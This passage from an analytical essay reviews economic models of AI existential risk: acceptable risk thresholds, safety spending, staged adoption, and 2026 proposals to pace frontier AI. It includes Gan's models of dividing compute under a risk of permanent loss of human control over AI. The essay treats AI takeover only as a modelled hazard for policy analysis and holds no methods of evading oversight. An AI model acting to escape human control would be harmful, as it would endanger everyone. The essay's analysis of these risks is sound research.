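Jones tests this with a second model in which society decides once whether to adopt the AI, and extinction either happens immediately or not at all. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year, or becomes infinite at once, which Jones calls a singularity. The discount rate minus the birth rate is 1%. For γ = 2, welfare with growth g and mortality m is proportional to

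$$U(g,m) = \frac{7}{0.01+m} - \frac{1}{0.01+m+g}$$

Without AI, welfare is 350 − 25 = 325. With 10% growth, it is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7, so society should accept a one-time risk of up to 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. A singularity removes the second term, but raises welfare only to 350 and the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

The acceptable risk changes far more if AI also helps people live longer. If it halves mortality to 0.5% a year, the first term rises from 350 to 467. With 10% growth, society should then accept a risk of up to 29%.

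| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are in the same units because both change the chance of being alive. The curvature of utility shrinks the value of an extra dollar but does not shrink the value of an extra year of life in the same way. Bostrom's break-even risks are high for the same reason, since his model counts almost nothing but life-years. At γ = 2 or 3, a planner should therefore care more about whether AI will cure diseases than about whether growth will be 10% or infinite.

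Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If the discount rate minus the birth rate falls from 1% to −0.45%, the acceptable risk for a singularity at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future that could be lost counts for more. But if AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Part of this increase comes from the fixed birth rate, which makes the population grow faster forever when fewer people die. Jones also considers a case in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespan. Even then, a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50%.

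### Is extinction just many deaths?

Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, because each person faces the same risk in both cases. Many people would disagree, and Jones concedes that their view could justify lower limits on risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025) develop the objection in *The Economics of p(doom)*, arguing that a person who takes a deadly risk can have children who survive, whereas human extinction would leave no descendants. Estimates of γ come largely from studies of individual behaviour, so using them may overstate how much risk humanity should accept.

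Growiec and Prettner suggest that extra aversion to extinction would act like a higher discount rate, and they test several rates. This approach does not work in Jones's first model, because the discount rate cancels out. A planner can instead give extinction extra weight directly. If extinction is twice as bad as the same number of separate deaths, a 1% risk has the same effect as a 2% risk, and society should never start the AI. The break-even weight is only 1.67, so with γ = 1 a modest change in the weight can reduce the optimal time to run the AI from 40 years to zero.

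Their own planner, with γ above 1, would sacrifice a great deal to reduce the risk, and might forgo the most advanced AI altogether if the risk could not fall to zero. They also point out that a few political leaders and heads of AI laboratories may make the real choice, and may fear extinction much less than most people do.

Jones replies that the models are meant to show which assumptions the decision to shut AI down depends on, not to settle that decision, and that a simple model is enough for this purpose. However, the first model leaves out the obvious option of spending money on making AI safer.

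### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks what share of GDP should go to reducing its dangers. Covid-19 inspired the question. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those infected.

In the model, society spends a share s of GDP each year for T years, after which humanity either survives or dies out. The chance of extinction is

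$$\delta(s) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,(1-\xi)^{Ts}$$

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the fraction of it that spending could ever remove. The effectiveness ξ is the fraction of that removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate. A typical person then chooses s to maximise

$$u(1-s) + \left(1-\delta(s)\right)\beta V$$

where V is the value of the person's remaining life after the T years and β discounts it to the present. With γ = 2, the best share satisfies

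$$(1-\xi)^{-Ts} = -T\ln(1-\xi)\;\varphi\,\delta_0\,\beta V\,(1-s)^2$$

American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption. Jones discounts what remains of this value after ten years, which makes βV about 122. With the other baseline values in the table below, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP, which lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. The calculation is selfish because it ignores everyone not yet born.

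Since nobody knows these inputs, Jones also draws them at random 10 million times, treating every value in a range as equally likely, and finds the best share for each draw.

| Input | Baseline | Range of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Removable fraction, φ | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Effectiveness, ξ | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of remaining life | 180 years of consumption | 90 to 270 |
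| Years until the risk arrives, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in 65.1% of the draws. In another 33.1%, where the risk is low or spending does little good, the best share of GDP to spend is zero. The best share averages 8.1% across the draws.

Jones repeats the exercise, but also counts the welfare of one future generation as large as the present one and raises the upper limit on δ₀ from 2% to 10%.

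| | Baseline draws | One future generation | Risk of up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the best shares | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Draws with a best share of zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Draws with a best share of at least 1% | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

### Assumed draws and posterior draws

Unlike the posterior draws in the safeguards example, these draws come from ranges that Jones chose, not from a data set, and no likelihood makes one value of ξ more plausible than another. The 65.1% is therefore a share of assumed ranges, like Tadepalli's 49%, and not a probability. In the last column of the table, raising one upper limit lifts the figure to 86.5% without any new evidence about AI.

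Assumed distributions can still show which combinations of inputs lead to zero spending, and a reader who accepts them as a prior can use them to make a decision. That reader should choose the single share with the highest expected welfare over all the draws, rather than average the shares that are best in each draw, just as the laboratory should not average the dates that its forecasting models recommend. Under Jones's formula and baseline ranges, the share with the highest expected welfare is about 10.6% of GDP, while the average is 8.1%. It is higher because spending too little in the dangerous draws loses more welfare than spending too much in the safe ones.

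A more serious problem is that the March 2025 draft measures the value of life in years of consumption but seems to count the cost of only one of the ten years of spending. At the baseline values, Jones estimates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. Yet spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. To count all ten years, an analyst must divide the right side of the condition for the best share by T.

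With this correction, the best share at the baseline values is zero. By a rough calculation, only about 16% of the baseline draws would justify any spending, and the best single share across all of them would also be zero. Jones keeps the headline figure of 1% in the published chapter, but its abstract also gives a simpler estimate that does spread the cost over time. In that estimate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth slightly more than a year's GDP, or about 5% of GDP a year over two decades, before allowing for how well the spending works.

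Jones could reply that the baseline is deliberately cautious. In a survey he cites, AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With δ₀ at 5% and the full cost included, the best share is about 8% of GDP. With δ₀ at 1%, counting one future generation brings the best share to about 5%. The break-even value of δ₀ for a selfish society is about 2.4%. So the model can still support heavy spending on safety, but only for people who think the risk is well above 1% or who care about future generations.

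### Learning about a disaster while adopting

In both of Jones's papers, society never learns more about the danger. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that does learn and can adopt AI one sector at a time. The old technology improves at a rate g_O and the new one at a faster rate g_N. The new technology will cause a disaster with probability μ, perhaps through disinformation or cyberattacks. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate λ per year.

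After the disaster, each sector that uses the new technology suffers yearly damage equal to d times its output. With probability η, the sector cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that none is coming, so by Bayes' rule

$$\frac{\mu_t}{1-\mu_t} = \frac{\mu_0}{1-\mu_0}\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

In one illustration, μ starts at 20% and λ is 5%. μ falls to 8.4% after 20 years without a catastrophe and to 3.3% after 40.

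Let R be the old technology's output as a fraction of the new one's. If the two technologies start out equally productive, a sector should switch when

$$1 - R > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{R}{\rho-g_O} + \frac{d-1}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is this year's gain from switching. On the right, μλη is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and traps the sector. The bracket is the loss if that happens, which is all future output from the old technology plus all future damage beyond what the new one produces. As with a firm's option to wait, the planner delays because a sector that has not switched can still avoid the loss. The least harmful sectors switch first, and adoption usually speeds up as fears of a disaster fade.

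Adoption is slow only when damage is large, some sectors cannot switch back, and information arrives over time. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it is more productive. The illustration sets ρ at 4%, g_O at 2% and η at one half, with d ranging from 1 to 5 across sectors. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year.

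If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. Its capacity for harm grows with its productivity, so being stuck with it is worse, and when its benefits grow nearly as fast as the planner discounts them, starting a few years later sacrifices little of their value. If damage is smaller than the sector's output (d below 1), faster growth instead brings adoption forward.

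The result also depends heavily on the discount rate. Future damage enters the formula through 1/(ρ − g_N), which at a discount rate of 4% is 71 for 2.6% growth and 500 for 3.8% growth. At that rate, the most harmful sector (d = 5) should switch after 43 years with slower growth and 59 with faster growth. At a discount rate of 5%, it should switch after 36 years with slower growth and 32 with faster growth. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that faster growth reduces adoption only after some date, and at a 5% discount rate every sector has switched before then. This example alone is therefore not enough reason for a regulator to slow adoption when AI progress is faster.

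Firms that bear only part of the damage will adopt too early. Taxing each sector at a different rate can correct this. A single tax delays adoption but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt, which is a problem if the uses that most harm the public are also the most profitable. In that case, the government can bar the new technology from the sectors where it could do the most harm until the danger looks small enough. None of these policies changes how fast the technology itself develops.

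### What if people learn only by using it?

In this model, society learns at the same rate no matter how widely it adopts the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and asks what happens if harms show up only in real use. Gans's model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit of b in each period, as well as damage of d if the technology is harmful, which has probability μ. The more widely society adopts the technology in the first period, the more likely it is to discover any harm before the second.

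Suppose b = 1, d = 4 and the second period counts 95% as much as the first. Without learning, society should adopt only if μ is below 25%. If it learns by using the technology and can later withdraw it, the expected payoff from full adoption is

$$1 - 4\mu + 0.95\,(1-\mu)$$

This is positive up to μ = 39%. A society that expects to lose from adopting the technology in the first period may still want to try it, because it can keep the technology if it proves safe and drop it if not.

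If society cannot reverse adoption, learning by use makes partial adoption the best choice for both optimists and pessimists. Without learning, society would adopt fully at μ = 20% and not at all at μ = 27%. With learning, the best first-period adoption levels are 68% and 45%, respectively.

Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also accept that early use might teach society something, and suggest experiments in a few sectors for future work. Gans's objection is stronger for harms that society can recover from than for extinction, which would leave nobody to learn from the trial. A school system, for example, can try an AI tutor in some classrooms and withdraw it if pupils learn less.

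Surviving such a trial would still be informative, which matters for Jones's first model, where the yearly risk stays at 1% however long humanity has survived. A 20% chance that AI is dangerous, with a 5% yearly risk if it is, also gives a 1% risk in the first year, but the risk then falls with each year that people survive. At γ = 2, the best length of time to run the AI rises from 4.5 years to 7.3. Under logarithmic utility, society should never switch the AI off, because g/δ now rises faster than the value of life, and the total risk can never exceed 20%.

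## Pacing frontier AI before the value of safety research is known

Bostrom's planner knows in advance how fast safety work will reduce the risk, but no real regulator does. Several 2026 proposals would nevertheless slow AI development to give safety researchers more time. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

### What the 2026 proposals would limit

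In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for pacing. Pacing means deliberately moderating how fast developers produce more capable AI systems. The signatories did not request a particular limit, so their request does not depend on any one estimate.

A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project set out four limits that the United States could impose on its own companies (*How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). The project also publishes Kokotajlo's timelines.

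| Limit | Example | What the regulator must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves customers | Whether anyone is improving frontier models |
| Compute floors | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research | How companies use their compute, and how fast capabilities are growing |
| Model lag | AI research may use only models that finished training nine months ago | Which models the researchers use |
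| Risk ceiling | At most 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself |

They think a risk ceiling would be ideal if well run, but it needs the most preparation and relies on subjective assessments. For the compute floors, they suggest tracking progress with a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index and adjusting the shares accordingly.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, focuses on a different estimate in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which is how much researchers could reduce the risk if they had more time. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would let them reduce it greatly, because today's models are good enough to learn from. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law that would include a waiting period, at first 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not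 use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

### Dividing a laboratory's compute

Apart from the risk ceiling, these proposals limit how companies use their compute or their models. None measures how much safety researchers would achieve with the extra time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes that quantity in a model of how a regulator should divide a laboratory's compute.

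Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI that fully automates coding and ends with one that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. The action is how to split compute among capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i), where x + s + i = 1. At full speed, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. Total compute, K, doubles every six months.

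Capability F rises from 0 to 1 at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\,\sqrt{xK}$$

where φ grows tenfold over the period because better AI does faster AI research. The square root and the growing compute both soften the effect of a cut. Halving the share for capability research at the start delays the end of the takeoff by only 4.1 months.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \sigma\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{s/0.05}\right)$$

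Here σ is the unknown productivity of safety research. Half of the learning at full speed needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the safety share speeds up learning by only 50%.

The hazard, or monthly rate of catastrophe, is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}$$

The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The first term, h, is the danger of operating a model of capability F, and it accumulates with every month spent at that level. The second is the danger of each step to a stronger model, and its total does not depend on how fast the laboratory takes the steps. Knowledge reduces both terms, and an increase of 0.69 in S halves them. If H is the total hazard over the takeoff, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

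Under this equation, two laboratories with the same F face very different risks if one knows much more about safety. This is a problem for any limit based on capability alone, such as a maximum score on a benchmark index.

Gan takes the risk figures from the AI Futures Project, which puts the probability of catastrophe at 75% at full speed and about 40% under strict risk limits. Treating the strict limits as a 12-month pause at the start gives σ = 0.086. A month of research at the usual safety share then removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The risk figures are one group's judgements, and the resulting probabilities are conditional on them, just as the shares of draws in Jones's simulations are conditional on the simulations' inputs.

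The regulator minimises H under two constraints. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about 2.1 months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

Suppose the regulator takes the extra safety compute from customers and keeps the shares constant. The value of services is proportional to the square root of customers' compute, so the budget allows their share to fall to

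$$i = 0.45 \times (1-0.115)^2 = 35.2\%$$

The safety share then rises from 5% to 14.8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%.

Doing more of the safety research early reduces the risk much more for the same loss of services. If the laboratory gives safety about 26% of its compute for roughly the first twelve months and 5% after that, the risk falls from 75% at full speed to 52%. A schedule with twelve stages lowers it to 51%. Early knowledge protects against more of the danger still to come. Early research also takes less service away from customers, since the laboratory has less compute at that stage and its models are weaker. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

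### Customers or capability research?

The regulator could also take the compute from capability research. This slows development, so knowledge has more time to build up before the most dangerous models arrive. Starting from the constant split above, an extra unit of safety compute removes 25% more hazard if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers.

But slower research also postpones the end of the takeoff, when the laboratory no longer needs half its compute for capability research. The cost of that delay depends on whether customers could use the freed compute. Capability research should give up compute when

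$$\frac{R_R}{c_R} > \frac{R_C}{c_C}$$

where R is the hazard removed by one more unit of safety compute, c is the value of the services lost, and the subscripts stand for research and customers.

For customers, the ratio is 3.29/39.3, or 0.084. If customers could immediately use all the freed compute, the ratio for capability research is 4.10/66.1, or 0.062, so customers should give up compute. If customers could use none of it, delay harms them less and the ratio for research is 4.10/37.1, or 0.111, so research should give up compute too. The two sources break even when customers can use 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff. Below that share, taking compute from research does less harm.

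After the takeoff, customers' share would be between 45% and 95%. If an assumption moves the break-even value outside this range, that assumption alone determines the answer.

| Assumption changed | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 63.5% |
| Full-speed risk anywhere from 5% to 90% | 63.5% |
| Takeoff of 9 or 36 months | 61% |
| Danger continues after the takeoff | at most 66% |
| Safety research a tenth as productive | 38% |
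| Service value rises with the 0.75 power of compute | 43% |
| Capability research has 65% of compute at full speed | 97% |
| Service budget of 34.5% | 107% |
| Service value rises with the fourth root of compute | 240% |

People who put the risk of catastrophe at 5% and at 90% can therefore agree on where extra safety compute should come from, but they could reach different answers if they disagree about how much compute a company uses for capability research. The answer changes when that share is about 64%. Anthropic's stock-market filing implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 served purposes other than paying customers. Gan concludes that, on those figures, extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research. This evidence is weak because the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

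Gan assumes a fixed budget instead of deriving its size, so multiplying every hazard by the same number doesn't change the best way to split it. The level of risk does affect how large the budget should be.

A break-even calculation fills part of this gap. Giving up 2.1 months of AI services lowers the probability of catastrophe by 24 percentage points if the full-speed risk is 75%, and by 2.4 points if it is 5%. This is worthwhile if avoiding a catastrophe matters more than keeping about 9 months of services in the first case, or 88 months in the second. Nearly everyone would give up seven years of AI services to avoid permanently losing control of AI, so a budget of 11.5% looks too low. With a budget of 69%, Gan's best schedule lowers the 75% risk to 21% if customers can use all the freed compute.

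### Rules fixed before the technology is known

So far the regulator has known σ. Gan then lists 13 possible safety technologies. They differ in how productive research is, whether knowledge loses value as models get stronger, and whether danger continues after the takeoff. In three of them, safety research has a spillover, meaning it also makes AI more capable.

The regulator must commit to constant shares that respect the budget and the deadline under all 13 technologies. From the shares that qualify, Gan picks those with the smallest worst-case regret (the minimax-regret rule). Regret is the extra probability of catastrophe, in percentage points, compared with the best constant shares for the true technology.

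| Can customers use the freed compute? | Service budget | Research share | Safety share | Worst regret | Worst regret without spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 11.5% | 50.0% | 14.5% | 5.90 | 0.00 |
| Yes | 34.5% | 49.5% | 30.5% | 6.52 | 0.28 |
| Yes | 69.1% | 36.5% | 41.5% | 7.78 | 0.17 |
| No | 11.5% | 41.0% | 14.0% | 4.86 | 0.15 |
| No | 34.5% | 29.5% | 27.0% | 7.37 | 0.10 |
| No | 69.1% | 21.5% | 41.0% | 8.36 | 0.17 |

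The rule in the first row is the best available under all ten technologies without a spillover. A Bayesian regulator would not need a posterior over those ten, because any set of probabilities would lead to the same action. Learning how productive safety research is would therefore have no value for this decision.

Finding out whether there is a spillover, meaning that safety research also speeds up development, would be worth much more. It would cut the worst regret in the first row from 5.90 points to zero. If there is a spillover, the takeoff ends sooner and customers lose less than the budget allows, so a regulator who knew about it would use the rest of the budget for more safety research.

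A rule can have low regret and still carry a high risk of catastrophe. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as the baseline, the rule in the first row has zero regret but a 97% probability of catastrophe, compared with 98% at full speed. A regulator who learned this would presumably want to stop, but Gan's model doesn't include that option, since every permitted rule completes the takeoff within 30 months. The productivity of safety research looks unimportant here partly because the model leaves out stopping, the action that depends on it most.

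### Promising a ceiling and a deadline

Productivity matters a great deal once the regulator promises a particular level of safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the same equations but requires the hazard to stay below 0.0492 a month. With three frontier companies, that is about 1.6% a month for each, close to the AI Futures Project's example. The paper also requires that no capability arrive more than 12 months late.

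The actions are six rules: four versions of the AI Futures Project's limits, a pause that moves research compute into safety, and a rule that moves compute from customers to safety without slowing research. The unknown is a, the productivity of safety research relative to the fitted value of σ. A promise counts as a guarantee only if it holds for every value of a that the regulator can't rule out.

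A short calculation shows when no rule can work.

1. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would bring a hazard of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling. S must therefore reach at least ln 57, or 4.05.
2. If all compute went to safety research, S would grow by 0.236 a month at a = 1. Reaching 4.05 would take 17.2 months.
3. The takeoff may last at most 18 + 12 = 30 months. The regulator therefore needs a to be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57.

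Gan also describes a policy that keeps both promises if a is at least 0.69. The laboratory uses all of its compute for safety research for the first 12 months. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then follow the original development path with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50% and put the rest into safety. Nobody knows whether such a policy exists if a is between 0.57 and 0.69.

At a = 0.69, this policy leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the baseline. Customers lose 13% of five years' services and get none for the first 30 months. If the regulator can rule out every value of a below 1, it can use a milder version with 7.5 months of initial learning. Customers then lose 4.1% of five years' services, and the risk at a = 1 is again 8%, whereas the stricter policy would have reduced it to 2%. The better evidence therefore reduces customers'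 losses without making the public safer.

A guarantee over every possible a depends only on the lowest value, much as the gamma-minimax safeguards date depended on the highest k. It can't be made if even one credible expert thinks a could be 0.5. Even with the guarantee, a hazard at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month would add up to a 77% probability of catastrophe over 30 months. The policies above do much better only because their hazard is far below the ceiling for most of the takeoff.

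The rules also have different effects when productivity is disappointing. Compute floors, pauses and lags cause the same delay whatever a is, but the risk varies. Under a ceiling, the delay varies instead. A laboratory that slows down just enough to obey Gan's ceiling falls 12 months behind at a = 1, 25 months at a = 0.5 and 52 months at a = 0.25.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk of catastrophe. Gan's version of the compute floors then raises the probability by 5.4 points, and a 21-month model lag raises it by 16.8, because the laboratory spends longer with dangerous models without learning anything. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the probability by 4.7 points, since the first models are fairly safe and the laboratory later passes through the dangerous levels faster with its larger stock of compute, but a pause that begins after month 12.8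 raises it. The benefit of the early pause depends on the uncertain assumption that a rapid catch-up makes each step no more dangerous.

### Adaptive speed limits

Regulators may also know less than the companies they regulate. A company can see warning signs in its own systems, and it may care less than society does about harm to others. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask which rule works best when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants.

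In their model, one company chooses the scale of a technology, ℓ, in each period and can never reduce it. The technology is either good, in which case society gains more as the scale grows, or bad, in which case it loses more. People learn which it is partly by scaling up and partly by waiting. The regulator can use any scheme of taxes and limits, φ, and looks for the one that achieves

$$\max_{\phi}\ \min_{\mathcal{I},\,U}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \beta^{t-1}\,V(\mu_t,\ell_t)\right]$$

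V is society's expected payoff when the probability that the technology is good is μ, and β is the discount factor. The minimum is over everything the company might know, 𝓘, and every set of preferences it might have, U.

They prove that an adaptive speed limit solves this problem. The regulator works out the path it would choose if it ran the company with only its own information, and forbids the company to go faster. The limit changes as new evidence arrives.

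Suppose the technology can run for two periods at full scale. In each, society gains 1 if it is good and loses 4 if it is bad, and there is a 15% chance that it is bad. Ignoring discounting, starting now is worth 2 × (0.85 − 0.60) = 0.5. If society will learn after the first period whether the technology is good, waiting is worth 0.85, so the limit is zero at first and then depends on what society learns. A company that bears only half of the harm would value starting now at 2 × (0.85 − 0.30) = 1.1, which is more than waiting is worth, so it would go ahead without the limit.

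The proof starts with a company that knows nothing the regulator doesn't. No rule can then do better than the regulator's own plan, so the value of that plan is the most any rule can guarantee. A better-informed company may choose to stay below the limit, but any information that leads a company that cares less about harm to hold back is also a good reason for society to hold back. In the example, if the regulator learned nothing by waiting, the limit would allow an immediate start, worth 0.5 to society. A company that privately knew whether the technology was good would start only if it was, and society's expected gain would rise to 1.7.

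A second theorem shows that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, this is the only optimal rule the regulator will never have reason to replace. This is an advantage when companies doubt that a regulator will keep its word.

The theorems assume that the company and the regulator start with the same prior, that scaling up is irreversible, and that the company knows at least as much as the regulator. They give the form of the rule, but the level of the limit still depends on a forecast. In the example, waiting is better than starting now only if the probability that the technology is bad exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. Koh and Sanguanmoo also allow a bad technology to become good as safety research advances, but the regulator then needs to know how quickly that happens, which is Gan's σ in another form.

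Amodei calls his waiting period a speed limit as well. It is adaptive to the extent that an agency could lengthen it.

### Rival laboratories

All three analyses leave out how competitors respond. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among several laboratories, each of which gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In an illustrative calculation, the takeoff lasts 18 months when three laboratories race and 69 months when all three must obey the same limit on their research shares. Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule.

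The 18 months that the allocation model treats as normal could therefore already result from a race. Competition also weakens Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, because a limit on one company doesn't control the technology if others can develop it too. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

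### Rival states

The other two models have a one-year deadline, which a takeoff of 69 months would miss by more than four years. The deadline represents a foreign rival. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that the runner-up would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

Taking safety compute from customers would still work with a shorter deadline, because it does not delay capability. The ceiling depends more on the deadline. If the rival could catch up in eight months, Gan's formulas imply that the minimum productivity would rise from 0.57 to 0.66, and that the policy of learning first would need 0.82 instead of 0.69. With 24 months, the two figures would fall to 0.41 and 0.48. An agreement that adds a year could therefore help the promise as much as a large improvement in safety research.

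A fixed deadline also ignores the effect of American policy on the rival. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing US companies would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and less to steal. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's answer to worries about China, which is that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. If either argument is right, a year is too short a deadline, though neither argument includes a figure to replace it.

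Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project replies that making the risk very small will take many years. The US lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks the slowdown will probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate with China. If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

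Gan's calibration shows where the two might disagree. If a laboratory pauses at the start of the takeoff for n months, with the usual safety share and no growth in compute, the total hazard becomes

$$H(n) = h_0\,\frac{1-e^{-\sigma n}}{\sigma} + H_0\,e^{-\sigma n}$$

where H₀ is the total hazard at full speed and h₀ is the monthly hazard of the first model (0.00235 if the full-speed risk is 75%, and proportionally less if H₀ is smaller). The next table applies this formula to two levels of initial risk and two levels of productivity.

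| Risk at full speed | Productivity of safety research | Risk after a 12-month pause | Risk after a 24-month pause | Pause needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | As fitted | 40% | 18% | 33 months |
| 75% | Half | 57% | 41% | 76 months |
| 25% | As fitted | 10% | 4% | 12 months |
| 25% | Half | 16% | 10% | 25 months |

Amodei's claim that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk is plausible in most of these cases. But the third is the only case in which a country with a one-year lead can reduce the risk to about 10%. Someone who starts from a 75% risk, or who doubts that safety research is so productive, has good reason to want an agreement with China. An estimate of σ and a better estimate of the initial risk would help settle the argument.

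The measures under discussion would delay AI progress by far less than a year. Lifland projects that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if it applied throughout the takeoff. Anthropic has also postponed a pretraining run by six weeks, which Lifland expects to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Even if a five-month delay worked as well as a pause at the start of the takeoff, it would lower a 75% risk only to about 60%.

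## Should these analyses guide policy?

Jones's model of safety spending starts from a 1% risk of extinction, and Gan's model of pacing starts from a 75% risk that people permanently lose control of AI. Both figures are judgements. A government that restricted AI development because of either model would face the objection that nobody knows these probabilities well enough to justify the restrictions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

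### Why the probabilities are hard to justify

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which records the insurer uses. There is no similar set of past events, or reference class, for extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

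A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They also use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a brain, but this assumption is much less certain than the physics of impacts and doesn't address loss of control.

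That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting) tried to persuade each other about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, but few people changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk at 3%, with the middle half of the experts ranging from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

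Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't settle who is right. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability, and another who does the same but never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. Those figures are for forecasters who answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a probability below 1%, so a tournament devoted to rare events could expose a forecaster who exaggerates them, though it wouldn't show that skill with other rare events carries over to AI.

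They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster does better to round up.

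The argument applies to governments. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, so it does not cover a laboratory that chooses a date for its own safeguards. They also support forecasts of milestones in AI progress if the milestone is clear and matters in practice. Milestones are often unclear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

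### Doing nothing also depends on the odds

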